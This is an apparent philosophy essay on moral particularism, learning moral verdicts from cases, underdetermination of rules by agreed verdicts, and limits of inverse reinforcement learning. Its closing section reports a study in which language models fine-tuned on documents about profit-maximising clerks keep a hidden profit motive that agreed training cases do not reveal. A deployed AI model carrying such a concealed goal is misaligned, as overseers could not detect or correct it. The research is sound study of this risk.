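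Ruth and Omar can both accept that injustice always counts against a division and still not know how much money Mina should get, because they disagree about which facts make a division unjust. A particularist can say that those facts vary with the context. Some philosophers, following John McDowell, go further and call justice shapeless. Hooker answers the particularist with a principle that uses no moral words: it always counts against an act that it would kill a self-conscious human being against their will when that person is not threatening anyone's physical safety. That principle is very plausible, but no comparable principle about dividing money has been accepted as readily.

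### Whether people without principles are reliable

Hooker's other objection is that particularists would be hard to trust. Suppose a farmer called Patty asks you to help bring in her crop this week, and promises to help with yours next month. Without the deal you will both go bankrupt. You have never met her, nobody can enforce the promise, and her reputation will not suffer if she breaks it. All you know is that she is a sincere particularist who lives by her beliefs. She thinks any fact could determine whether a promise counts, so next month she may decide that, in the circumstances, hers counts for nothing.

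Gerry, another farmer, offers you the same deal, but he accepts principles like Ross's. He thinks a free and honest promise always counts, and would break it only for something like saving the life or limb of someone he has a special responsibility for. You cannot be certain how big a risk to his brother would keep him away, but you know roughly what to worry about. Hooker says you should choose Gerry.

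Hooker claims only that if Patty's view and Gerry's are otherwise equally plausible, we should prefer Gerry's because of the gain in trust. He does not assume that Patty will make more moral mistakes. Someone who thought that promises bind absolutely would be even more dependable than Gerry, but Hooker thinks that view is false.

Dancy replies that we can rely on people "by and large to do what is right in the circumstances", just as we rely on them to act sensibly without giving them principles of good sense. Chappell grants that Gerry is predictable only to people who know his principles, but still thinks it is easier to work out what follows from a set of principles than from Patty's way of weighing reasons.

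Hooker's example is persuasive largely because it leaves out how the parties have behaved in the past. People normally judge strangers by their record, and a particularist with a long history of keeping promises would be a safer partner than a generalist with none. Hooker admits that some of his best friends call themselves particularists and that he would trust them completely, but he suggests that they may be following general principles without realising it. This makes his objection difficult to test, because any dependable particularist could be an unwitting generalist. The objection also concerns the outlook people should adopt, and particularism might be true even if a society did better not to believe it. The objection does still apply to a system that divides money. If Mina knows neither the system's rule nor its record, she is in much the same position as someone dealing with Patty.

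### Principles as generics

If moral principles have exceptions but people still need them, the principles may be like the sentence "tigers are striped". An albino tiger does not make that sentence false. Linguists call such sentences *generics*, and Ravi Thakral argues in *Moral Principles as Generics* that "stealing is wrong" is one of them.

Thakral relies on the fact that generics stay true despite exceptions and do not indicate how common the exceptions are. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only fertile females lay them. "Ticks carry Lyme disease" is true although most ticks do not carry it, while "books are paperbacks" sounds false although most books are. Similarly, "stealing is wrong" would remain true even if most actual thefts turned out to be excusable, and it would be an odd answer to "how many thefts are wrong?" Some generics, such as "bishops move diagonally" in chess, seem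 to have no exceptions, and Thakral thinks a few moral principles, such as the one against torturing babies, may have none either.

Other philosophers have proposed principles that allow exceptions in different ways. Mark Lance and Margaret Little hold that lying is wrong under normal conditions, and that a game in which the players enjoy deceiving each other is not normal in the relevant sense. Holton thinks a principle includes an unstated clause, "and that's it", meaning that no other principle supersedes it on the facts of the case. Cullity speaks of *presumptive* reasons, which count unless something undermines them. All three accounts can accommodate the example of the stolen book.

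Dancy denies that Lance and Little's generalisations are principles, because a principle would have to determine the moral status of every act and guide people even in exceptional cases. Chappell replies that hardly any generalist believes in principles that powerful. If a principle only has to settle most cases, Lance and Little's generalisations qualify, and the two sides differ only over how many principles there are and how much they matter. Dancy allows that the truth may turn out to lie between particularism and generalism.

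Generics are much less useful than exceptionless principles for reaching verdicts. The fact that ticks carry Lyme disease doesn't justify concluding that a particular tick has it, and Thakral is similarly pessimistic about justifying a verdict on a particular theft by saying that stealing is wrong. He still thinks that principles help people learn about morality and explain it to others. His view also helps explain how people can share a principle but disagree about cases. Ruth, Omar and Hana could all accept the generic that people who work longer should get more, and still have to decide whether the partner with the broken wrist was an exception.

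## Whether learning from cases requires a hidden principle

If nobody can state the principle that decides whether the broken wrist was an exception, it is puzzling how people learn to judge such cases. Children hear adults call some things fair and others unfair, perhaps a few hundred times, and then apply the words to situations no adult has mentioned. The philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that nobody could do this if particularism were true.

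### The pattern argument

Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People learn the word "right" from a finite number of examples.
2. They can then apply it correctly to new cases.
3. They could not do so unless right acts had something in common, in non-moral terms, that learners pick up from the examples.
4. If right acts have something in common in non-moral terms, a general principle connects it with their being right.
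5. So there are moral principles.

The three philosophers give an example of how moral judgements change with non-moral information. We learn that somebody broke a promise, and judge the act wrong. We then learn that breaking it was the only way to save a life, and decide that it was right. When we hear that many more people died as a result, we go back to our first verdict. Our verdicts change with the facts in an orderly way, and they argue that there must be a pattern behind this order.

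The pattern can be complicated enough for a feature to count for an act in one setting and against it in another, so Dancy's example of the stolen library book is no objection. It can also be what Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, calls a disjunctive commonality. Wittgenstein observed that games have no single feature in common. Like members of a family, one game shares one feature with a second, and the second shares a different feature with a third. Jackson and his colleagues reply that all games still share the property of having at least one of these features.

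The argument opposes the claim that moral words are shapeless, meaning that the acts a moral word applies to have no non-moral pattern in common. Tsu defends this claim and accepts that it follows from the view that no principles connect non-moral features with moral verdicts. Dancy has objected that it misdescribes his particularism.

The first two premises are plausible, at least for plain cases. People's rankings of theft and violence are largely consistent, though Tsu mentions, without relying on them, psychological experiments suggesting that people's moral reactions are only a jumble. The second premise is more doubtful for the division of money. Ruth and Omar both learned "fair" from examples and both apply it confidently to new stalls, but they apply it differently. If the argument works for each of them, it shows that there is one pattern in Ruth's verdicts and another in Omar's,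 but not that they share a pattern or that either pattern is correct.

### McDowell on codifying virtue

The case against the third premise begins with John McDowell, who argued in "Virtue and Reason" (1979) that nobody can codify what virtue requires. However carefully someone wrote down her views on kindness as rules, she would eventually meet a case where applying them mechanically struck her as wrong. She need not have changed her mind, because no rules could have captured her understanding of kindness.

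McDowell rejects as a prejudice the common belief that anyone who moves rationally from old cases to new ones must be following a rule that could be written down. He borrows Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who is adding two each time and has reached 1,000. Everybody expects 1,002 next, but stating the rule can't guarantee it, because the pupil also has to understand the rule as others do. In McDowell's view, people apply a rule in the same way because they share interests and reactions, which Wittgenstein called a form of life.

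In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), McDowell applied the point to moral and evaluative words in general. Suppose somebody listed all the acts that people correctly call cruel and described each in non-moral terms. McDowell thinks there may be no way, in those terms, to say why these acts and no others belong together. Someone who had only the descriptions might then be unable to judge whether a new act was cruel.

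Tsu illustrates this with a grown man who puts on colourful costumes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese onlooker would see this as filial piety. An outsider might watch several such dances, notice what they had in common, and still not know why anyone called them pious. The example is weaker than it seems, because the outsider could still classify the next dance correctly. He would probably misclassify an act that looked quite different, such as a daughter turning down a job abroad. So the outsider's difficulty depends on how varied the acts are and how few of them he has seen.

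McDowell's claim is also weaker than it may sound. Pekka Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* distinguishes two versions of it. The first is that the meaning of a word like "cruel" doesn't supply a non-moral pattern, so people can understand the word without knowing one. The second is that there is no such pattern to find, even after long moral inquiry. Only the second contradicts Jackson and his colleagues. McDowell's remarks about rules support at most the first, and he argued only that nothing rules out the second. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the second in the literature. The boldest conclusion he has seen anyone openly defend is Simon Kirchin's, that for all we know moral words are shapeless, meaning that they follow no non-moral pattern. Väyrynen replies that for all he knows they are not shapeless. He adds that a pattern too complex for anyone to express would still be a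 pattern, so failing to find a short one doesn't show that there is none.

Väyrynen mainly argues that shapelessness would prove little even if it were real, because it is not limited to moral words. "Pain" may be shapeless too. If creatures with quite different bodies can all feel pain, their pains may have nothing in common that someone could describe without psychological words. Philosophers of mind accept this possibility without drawing dramatic conclusions from it. Psychologists could still make true general statements about pain. Likewise, "injustice always counts against an act" could be true even if nobody could describe injustice in non-moral terms. But that principle would not help a learner that received only non-moral descriptions.

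### What a competent judge has to pick up

Dancy's own reply, *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), came out a year before the published version of the argument it answers. The argument is that an extreme particularist cannot explain how people acquire moral concepts, because people learn these concepts from instances that must be similar in ways only a generalist can allow. Dancy argues that this inference is unsound. According to Tsu, he drew on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one. Rosch thought that people learn most concepts through features of the typical examples, which the untypical ones may lack.

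Tsu adds two further objections. John Horty explains competence by defaults, which are generalisations that people hold until something defeats them. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, then withdraws the conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Jay Garfield argues that creatures with limited minds could learn a common pattern only if it was short and clear. Somebody should have been able to state such a pattern, yet no one has done so convincingly even for the word "game".

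Rosch's and Horty's accounts show that learners need not grasp a feature that all the instances share, but not that the instances lack a pattern. If people classify an animal as a bird by how closely it resembles a robin and other typical birds, that resemblance is a pattern, although ornithologists wouldn't define birds that way. Garfield's objection is better, but it assumes that people can learn only what they can state, whereas people can recognise a friend's face without being able to say which measurements distinguish it.

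Jackson and his colleagues also have an argument that does not depend on learning. They consider it a platitude that words apply to things because of what those things are like. This is why we ask people who defend abortion why they oppose infanticide, and people who condemn contraception as unnatural why they do not condemn spectacles. If right acts were "a mess" at the non-moral level, it would be incredible that people consistently applied the same word to all of them and to nothing else.

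Tsu's counterexample is jade. People apply the word consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different structures and chemical compositions. Tsu admits that both share the property of being jadeite or nephrite, but dismisses this as a trivial pattern that nobody wants to deny.

This argument is too hasty. A list of every piece of jade ever dug up would be trivial because it wouldn't help anyone classify the next piece, but a geologist can use "jadeite or nephrite" to classify stones that are still in the ground. Jade therefore supports the view that people can learn an untidy concept when it consists of a few tidy parts. Tsu makes a stronger argument when he says that similarity depends on how we measure it, and that Jackson and his colleagues don't say how they would measure it for acts.

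The third premise is therefore plausible if "something in common" includes any pattern, however long, that a learner could use on new cases. But then the fourth premise becomes doubtful, because people normally expect a principle to be something they can state and use in an argument. A pattern that nobody can state would not help Ruth justify her verdict to Omar. Generalists and particularists could both accept that such a pattern exists and still disagree about whether it counts as a principle.

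### Why both sides turned to neural networks

In his 1999 reply, Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how somebody could learn right from wrong without principles. A network consists of simple units joined by connections, and training adjusts the strengths of these connections, called weights. The programmer supplies a rule for adjusting the weights but no moral rules, and the trained network contains numbers but no sentences about killing or promises.

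A generalist can draw the opposite conclusion. Networks are very good at finding patterns that their programmers can't describe, and Jackson and his colleagues need only such a pattern. Both sides could therefore appeal to the same network, and what it had learned became an empirical question.

The philosopher Marcello Guarini did this in a series of papers between 2006 and 2013. His Moral Case Classifier is a small network with 8 input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit. Another 24 units store the previous state of the hidden units, as a kind of short-term memory. In each case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. The other details come from six possible motives, such as revenge or self-defence, and eight possible consequences, such as saving many innocent lives. The network receives a case one phrase at a time and should output 1 if the act is permissible and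 −1 if it is not.

Guarini tried two ways of training the network. In the first, it got no verdict until it had received the whole case. In the second, it learned to classify the case as each phrase came in, much as people revised their view of the broken promise. The second method was always faster, and sometimes it worked where the first failed altogether. In the latest simulations, he used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing.

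Some of the cases come from a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson. You wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson thought you may disconnect yourself, and compared this with abortion after rape. Guarini trained the network to permit letting someone die to escape an imposed burden, but to forbid killing for the same purpose. The training set included four cases of each kind. The network classified all 33 test cases of killing as impermissible and all 33 of letting die as permissible.

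To find out how the network did this, Guarini tested it on incomplete cases. It classified "Jill kills Jack" as impermissible, though he had never directly trained it on that case. When he replaced the verb with a meaningless signal and added that Jill gained freedom from an imposed burden, the network classified the case as permissible. He concluded that killing counted against an act, that freedom from a burden counted in favour, and that killing outweighed freedom when both were present.

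He then examined the hidden units, where each case produces 24 numbers and so corresponds to a point in a 24-dimensional space. Similar cases lie close together in this space. The training data did not label which cases were similar, so this arrangement was a by-product of learning the verdicts. Permissible and impermissible cases lay on opposite sides along the direction in which the points varied most. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents each generally moved a case towards the impermissible side, while self-defence, freedom from a burden and the relief of extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible side.

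He was surprised that a case of killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network's final output was "impermissible". (He measured closeness by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how far a cluster spreads in each direction.) He explains that killing counts towards "impermissible" and freedom from a burden towards "permissible" throughout the network, but their weights change, so that freedom outweighs killing in the hidden units and the reverse holds at the output. This might suggest why people can find Thomson's comparison persuasive while still condemning the killing.

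Guarini interprets these results as showing that the network contains contributory standards like Ross's, each of which always counts in the same direction but with a weight that varies. He argues that if "killing to escape a burden" worked as an indivisible whole, it would be a mystery why adding or removing one part moved a case in a regular way.

Guarini also argues more generally that if features have no tendency of their own outside the particular cases where they occur, as the most extreme holism holds, then nothing learned about killing in one case would carry over to the next. A judge would be what he calls a massive lookup table, with no entry for a new case. Dancy avoids this by allowing features a *default* direction, which other features can cancel or reverse.

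Guarini uses an example to show that a feature can still count for or against an act when other considerations outweigh it. A party is stuck in a cave because a large man has blocked the only way out. In one version they can escape only by killing him, in another by gravely wounding him, and in a third by asking him to make a little effort. Even someone who thinks all three acts are permissible will find the first more like the second than like the third. The natural explanation is that killing and wounding still count against the act when the lives of the others outweigh them.

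The argument against extreme holism is convincing, but the simulations are weaker evidence about morality. Guarini chose the phrases and the verdicts, and a small stock of phrases like "self-defence" is unlikely to produce the sort of reversal in Dancy's stolen book example. A network trained on cases where features behave regularly can be expected to learn that they do. The simulations also don't test shapelessness, which concerns patterns in non-moral terms, because a description that mentions "innocents" is already partly moral. The network shows that a learner can acquire something like principles without being given any, which is a problem for Dancy's use of networks, but it doesn't show that people learn in the same way.

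### From old cases straight to new ones

In *Moral particularism and transduction*, the Princeton philosopher Gilbert Harman (2005) argues that somebody can be justified in a moral judgement about a particular case without first accepting an exceptionless principle, even tacitly. His argument relies on a kind of inference that Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, called transduction.

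The usual procedure is to infer a rule from the judged cases and apply it to new ones. The learner's inductive bias is then a limited set of candidate rules. Without that limit, as Harman and Kulkarni explain in a summary of their book *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), the data would permit every possible verdict on the new cases. Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis measured the flexibility of a set of rules by what is now called its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. An example is the set of rules of the form "an equal split is fair if the partners' hours differ by less than *t*", with a different *t* for each rule. An equal split at any one stall can be labelled fair or unfair, depending on *t*. But given two stalls with different gaps in hours, no rule labels the split with the larger gap fair and the other unfair, so the VC dimension is 1.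 When the VC dimension is finite, a learner that picks the rule with the fewest errors on the judged cases will, given enough of them from the same source as the new cases, very probably do almost as well on the new cases as the best rule in the set.

In transduction, the learner also knows which new cases it has to judge, and it looks for verdicts only on those. Suppose a market manager has records of two stalls whose partners split a weekend's takings equally. At the first, one partner had worked an hour longer than the other, and everyone called the split fair. At the second, the difference was ten hours, and everyone called the split unfair. The manager must now judge five more stalls, with differences of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 hours.

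A *nearest-neighbour* learner gives each new stall the verdict on the most similar old one. The six-hour stall is five hours from the first record and four from the second, so the learner classifies its equal split as unfair. The other four stalls are closer to the first record, so it classifies theirs as fair.

Another common method is to place the boundary between fair and unfair in the middle of the widest gap between cases. Using only the two old cases, this puts the boundary at 5.5 hours and gives the same verdicts as before. A transductive learner applies the method to the old and new cases together, without being told the verdicts on the new ones. The differences are now 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 10 hours, and the widest gap is between 6 and 10. With the boundary there, all five new splits are judged fair.

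Transduction can do better when few cases have been judged and the verdicts tend to change where cases are scarce. Handwritten digits are a good example, because most sevens look like other sevens and few marks are halfway between a seven and a two. The verdicts on the stalls may not follow this pattern. If people start to object at 4.5 hours, the transductive learner misjudges two of the new stalls and the nearest-neighbour learner misjudges one.

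Harman argues that transduction can be reasonable because it can be more effective than inferring a general rule, and that the same is true of moral judgement. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a justified verdict must rest on a principle the judge already accepts. The argument leaves open whether there are true moral principles, and Harman says it is a difficult empirical question whether people ever reason this way.

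Transductive learning raises another difficulty when the verdicts concern justice. If the six-hour stall had been the only new one, the widest gap would have been between 1 and 6 hours, and the learner would have called its equal split unfair. The verdict changes because of four other, unrelated stalls. A partner who worked six hours longer could reasonably complain that someone in exactly her position would have won if judged on another day. Harman is concerned with what it is reasonable to believe, but a reasonable way to form beliefs may still be an unfair way to decide what people get.

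### Thagard's objection

Thagard (2009), in *Inference to the Best Inductive Practices*, replies that part of this is old. Mill described inference directly from one case to another, and Bertrand Russell recommended it. Russell thought that if we know certain people have died and want to know whether Socrates will, we should argue straight from them to him. It is more likely that Socrates is mortal than that everyone is, since Socrates could be mortal even if someone else were not. Thagard adds that psychologists have long studied such inferences. On one theory, people store concepts as collections of examples. The usual view of neural networks is that their weights encode statistical patterns instead of rules.

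He agrees that using the new cases themselves is novel, but knows of no evidence that people can do it when they learn concepts. He also objects that we want more from an inference than reliability. Someone who has seen many drunks can classify a staggering stranger as drunk, but to explain the staggering they need a generalisation, such as that people who drink a lot lose control of their movements.

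Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson*, doubt that Thagard's examples avoid rules. A trained simple network gives a definite output for every possible input, so it defines a function from the features of a case to a classification, and such a function is a rule. The same is true of nearest-neighbour learning. With its two records, the learner in the market example will always call an equal split fair below 5.5 hours and unfair above, although it seemed to compare one stall with another. On the need for understanding, they answer that a learner can favour rules that people find illuminating, and that they never meant statistical learning theory to cover all inductive reasoning.

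Their answer about rules is correct, and it applies to Dancy's networks as well as to Thagard's. It also shows that transduction is unusual because the learner has no fixed rule from the features of a single stall to a verdict. Its verdict depends on the other stalls in the batch. But the learner will do well only if the verdicts follow some pattern, so transduction doesn't support the idea that right acts share no pattern.

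### What a trained model proves

Some function fits any finite list of judged cases without contradictions, since the list itself is one. If a model also does well on cases held back from training, that shows the verdicts follow a pattern it could learn from a limited number of examples. This is evidence for the modest part of Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument. It is weaker evidence for a pattern in non-moral terms, because ordinary descriptions of cases often use words like "cheated" and "innocent". A model such as Delphi, which researchers trained on people's everyday moral verdicts, was also first trained on a great deal of other human writing, and may have picked up from it some of the shared interests and reactions that McDowell thought an outsider would lack.

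The function need not be short. Even Guarini's tiny network has more than 200 weights, not counting the connections from its memory. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, calls a standard *surveyable* if it is short and simple enough for people to reason with consciously. A principle that filled a thousand encyclopaedia volumes would not be surveyable, but he points out that a computer might use it without difficulty. He estimates that the Debian 4.0 operating system, which had over 200 million lines of code, would fill about that many volumes. So a machine may be able to follow a principle that no human could check, teach or argue about.

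A short function may also be one that nobody accepts. The manager's nearest-neighbour learner follows a short rule that agrees with every verdict in the records. But the people who gave those verdicts never mentioned five and a half hours, and probably none of them would defend it as the point where an equal split becomes unfair. If a partner at the six-hour stall asked why she should get more than half, the only answer based on the learner's rule would be that six is closer to ten than to one.

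## Why agreed cases leave new cases undecided

A cut-off at two hours or at nine would fit the manager's two records as well as the one at five and a half. This is an example of *underdetermination*, in which several incompatible rules fit the same finite set of verdicts. Few people would care where that cut-off falls, but underdetermination matters more when the rules that fit the verdicts express rival principles of justice.

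### Twelve jars of honey

Asha and Ben keep bees together and have 12 jars of honey to divide. Rule P divides the jars in proportion to the days each of them worked. Rule N ignores work and leaves them both with the same number of jars, counting any they already had. If Asha worked *a* days and Ben *b*, and they already have *g* and *h* jars, Asha's share is

12*a* / (*a* + *b*) under P, and (12 + *h* − *g*) / 2 under N.

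| Case | Days worked (Asha, Ben) | Jars already held | Rule P | Rule N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 |
| Second | 2, 1 | 0, 4 | 8 / 4 | 8 / 4 |
| Third | 1, 2 | 0, 4 | 4 / 8 | 8 / 4 |

In the second case, Asha gets 8 jars under P because she did two thirds of the work. Under N, she gets 8 because Ben has 4 jars left from last year, and this leaves them with 8 each. In the third case, only the days worked change. Asha now gets 4 jars under P, which leaves Ben with 12 in all, but she still gets 8 under N. Someone who knew only the first two verdicts could not tell which answer the judges would give in the third case.

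More agreed cases of the same kind would not help. P and N agree whenever Asha's share of the work is ½ + (*h* − *g*)/24. For instance, if Ben starts with six more jars than Asha and she does three quarters of the work, both give her 9 jars. For every gap of up to 12 jars, there is a share of the work at which P and N agree. If jars can be partly full, a collector could therefore gather a million different agreed cases and still know nothing about the third case.

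Many other rules fit too. For any number *w*, a rule can give Asha *w* times her share under P plus (1 − *w*) times her share under N. Where P and N agree, every such rule gives the same answer they do. In the third case, the rule gives her 8 − 4*w* jars, which is 6 if *w* is ½, none if *w* is 2, and all 12 if *w* is −1. So every possible division in the third case follows from some rule that fits the first two. The rules at the ends of that range are bizarre, but the agreed verdicts don't exclude them.

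In general, let *F* be the set of rules a learner is willing to consider, and let the agreed cases *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ have the verdicts *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ. The rules that remain possible are

*V* = { *f* in *F* : *f*(*x*₁) = *y*₁, …, *f*(*x*ₙ) = *y*ₙ }.

The agreed cases decide a new case only if every rule in *V* gives the same verdict on it. If *F* contains every possible rule, the agreed cases decide no new case, so a learner has to rely on its inductive bias. A learner whose *F* contains P but not N will confidently give Asha 4 jars in the third case, and its records will not show that N fitted the agreed cases equally well.

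*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a limit on how well any procedure can decide new cases from agreed cases alone. Suppose two villages have identical records of agreed cases, but the right answer to the third case is P's in the first village and N's in the second. A program that sees only the records must behave the same way in both. If it gives Asha 4 jars in 70% of runs, it can give her 8 in at most 30%, so it will be wrong at least 70% of the time in the second village, where 8 is right. Any such program will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of the villages, however long the records are.

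### Grue and quus

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a general form of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called an object "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a certain time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald observed before *t* is both green and grue. That evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements predict different colours for emeralds first observed after *t*. A rule of justice can have the same form, such as one that applies P to cases judged before 2030 and N to later ones.

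Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since which definitions mention a time depends on the language we start with. People who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would have to mention a time to define "green". Similarly, if a learner prefers simple rules, the rule it picks can depend on how the collector describes the cases. The short rule "make these equal" is N if the records list how many jars each person ends up with, and P if they list jars per day of work.

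Goodman's solution was to prefer terms that people have often used in successful predictions, which he called entrenched. This rules out "grue" and the rule that changes in 2030, but it doesn't help us choose between P and N, because people have long both paid each other for work and given more to those who have less. In that respect the honey is a harder case than the emeralds, since nobody believes that emeralds are grue.

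Saul Kripke's puzzle, from *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), is about meaning rather than prediction. Suppose somebody has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines "quus" as an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum this person has done fits both addition and quus. When she now answers 125 to "68 + 57", Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that she meant *plus* all along and not *quus*, and argues that no fact about her does.

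This puzzle casts doubt on the assumption that the judges already follow a definite rule and the learner only lacks the data to find it. A judge who has met only cases like the first two may never have had to choose between work and need. Her verdict on the third case might be a new decision rather than a report of a standard she already held. Kripke's solution, which he found in Wittgenstein, makes correctness depend on what a community accepts. That works well for addition because nearly everybody answers 125, but it would not work for the third case if half the village said 4 jars and the other half said 8.

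### What a test score guarantees

Statistical learning theory offers guarantees about new cases, but the simplest form of the theory assumes that old and new cases are drawn independently from the same probability distribution (Harman and Kulkarni, 2009, *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"*).

If P and N give different answers for 1% of the divisions that come up in Asha and Ben's village, the probability that 300 divisions picked at random include none of these is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if the rules give the same answers for 300 random divisions, a learner can be fairly confident that they differ on no more than about 1% of the village's cases, and that choosing the wrong rule will cause few mistakes there. Now suppose a drought forces the poorest beekeepers to take second jobs, so that the people with the least honey also do the least beekeeping. P and N will give different answers for most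 of these partnerships. The 1% bound doesn't apply to them, because they don't come from the distribution that the 300 divisions were drawn from.

Even without a drought, the guarantee covers only average accuracy. If one case in a hundred involves a partner who is both poor and ill, a learner could treat every such partner unjustly and still score 99%.

Collectors often break the condition by keeping only the cases their judges agree on. The ETHICS dataset excludes items that divided its judges, and Robinson and Kurzban kept disputed principles out of their crime scenarios. This removes the cases that would show which principle the judges hold. Suppose P and N differ in 200 of 1,000 divisions, and a large panel with supporters of both rules judges them all. If the collector keeps only the unanimous verdicts, all 200 are lost. Both rules then score 100% on the training cases and the held-out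 test cases, but they will give different answers in one in five of the cases the system handles in use.

With small panels, this kind of filtering can also exaggerate a majority. Suppose 80% of judges follow P and 20% follow N, and three judges picked at random decide each case. On a division where the rules differ, all three will follow P with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, and all three will follow N with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. About 104 of the 200 divisions will pass the filter, and about 102 of those will have P's verdict. One judge in five follows N, but fewer than 2% of the remaining verdicts on these cases do, so a learner could easily mistake them for noise.

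### Familiar cases and extreme ones

People can also go years without noticing that they follow different rules. Scott Alexander's essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) uses strength as an example to explain why. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, so it rarely matters which of the two we mean when we call someone strong. But the person with the strongest arms seldom has the strongest grip.

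He thinks "happiness" works the same way. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries rank highest when people report how much positive emotion they feel. A child might learn the word by hearing a millionaire with a loving family called happy and a prisoner in constant pain called unhappy. These examples don't tell her whether happiness depends on how people rate their lives or on how they feel. She will still have an opinion about whether a satisfied but unemotional Finn is happier than a cheerful Costa Rican who rates his life lower, and another child who learned from the same examples may disagree.

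Alexander believes that people learn morality from a similar set of easy examples. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules all condemn stealing from the poor. He borrows Nassim Taleb's words "Mediocristan" for these familiar cases and "Extremistan" for the cases where moral theories disagree. He compares the theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then end on opposite sides of the map. He adds that one person may want to follow all the lines at once, and will find every choice beyond West Oakland repugnant.

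The honey example shows that this can happen even when the cases aren't extreme. The third division involves the same people and jars as the second, with the working days reversed. Features that went together in the old cases no longer go together in the new one, as often happens in ordinary life. Alexander himself doubts that his title is the right metaphor, because the person with the best grip still has fairly strong arms. A universe converted into nervous tissue feeling euphoria might delight a utilitarian, but a religious believer would consider it an abomination, not merely second best.

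### Inferring values from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover the reward function behind a person's actions, so it learns from what people do instead of from their verdicts. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such a learner must assume something about how people's behaviour relates to what they value.

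In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show how much depends on that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns what the person values into behaviour. The learner sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner produces the same behaviour whatever the person values. Suppose Ben lets Asha take 8 jars. He may want them to end up equal and be good at achieving it, or he may want to keep everything for himself and be very bad at it.

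The second explanation sounds absurd, but choosing the simplest explanation wouldn't reliably rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. They argue that some of the shortest explanations are useless, such as that the person values nothing and just happens to act this way. A sensible explanation is longer because it has to specify which biases people have and how strong they are. Reversing all the person's values and giving them a planner that always chooses the worst action by those reversed values adds hardly any length, so we can't even use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their opposites.

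The claim about simplicity depends on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, and the claim that sensible explanations are long rests on an informal argument, but the basic theorem needs neither. The problem it describes is deeper than the one with the honey, because further observations don't solve it. If Ben behaves differently in the third case, a learner can explain that as another mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people value and how they go wrong, which it can't get from observation alone. They infer that people share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational.

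Rawls's conditions for considered judgements could serve as assumptions of this kind. If we trust only verdicts from informed judges with nothing to gain, we assume that such judges rarely misreport their own standards. The Norwegian economists also had to make an assumption about greed before they could infer students' ideals from the money the students kept. Judges' beliefs create a further difficulty. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the identification problem is whether a person's pattern of choices fixes a unique combination of rewards, beliefs and concern for the future. A judge who gives Asha 8 jars in the third case may support N, or may support P and wrongly believe that Asha did most of the work.

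Such ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data would lead to the same result in the intended use (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*). P and N are therefore interchangeable as long as every division resembles the first two.

The same work shows that learned values can fail to carry over when circumstances change. Suppose a crop yields a good harvest half the time and a poor one otherwise. A farmer who values each harvest at 10 will behave like one who values the good harvest at 20 and the poor one at 0, because the average is 10 for both. If the climate changes and the harvest is always poor, planting is still worth 10 to the first farmer but nothing to the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of data, the data place essentially no constraint on the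 learned values wherever the consequences of acts have changed. The theorem assumes that people may value an act differently depending on its outcome, as they do in most judgements about justice.

### An experiment with two motives

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with language models that is much like the honey example. The models act as clerks who assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk can follow a loosely egalitarian charter, which favours the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers first trained one copy of a model on documents about clerks who follow the charter and another on documents about clerks who maximise profit. They then trained both copies on the same 8,192 assignments, in which following the charter and maximising profit always led to the same choice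 of crew.

When the researchers tested the models on assignments where the two motives conflict, the first followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The 8,192 agreed cases were consistent with both motives, so the earlier documents determined which one each model followed. The researchers then replaced 164 of the cases, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. After this change, the first model followed the charter 13% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

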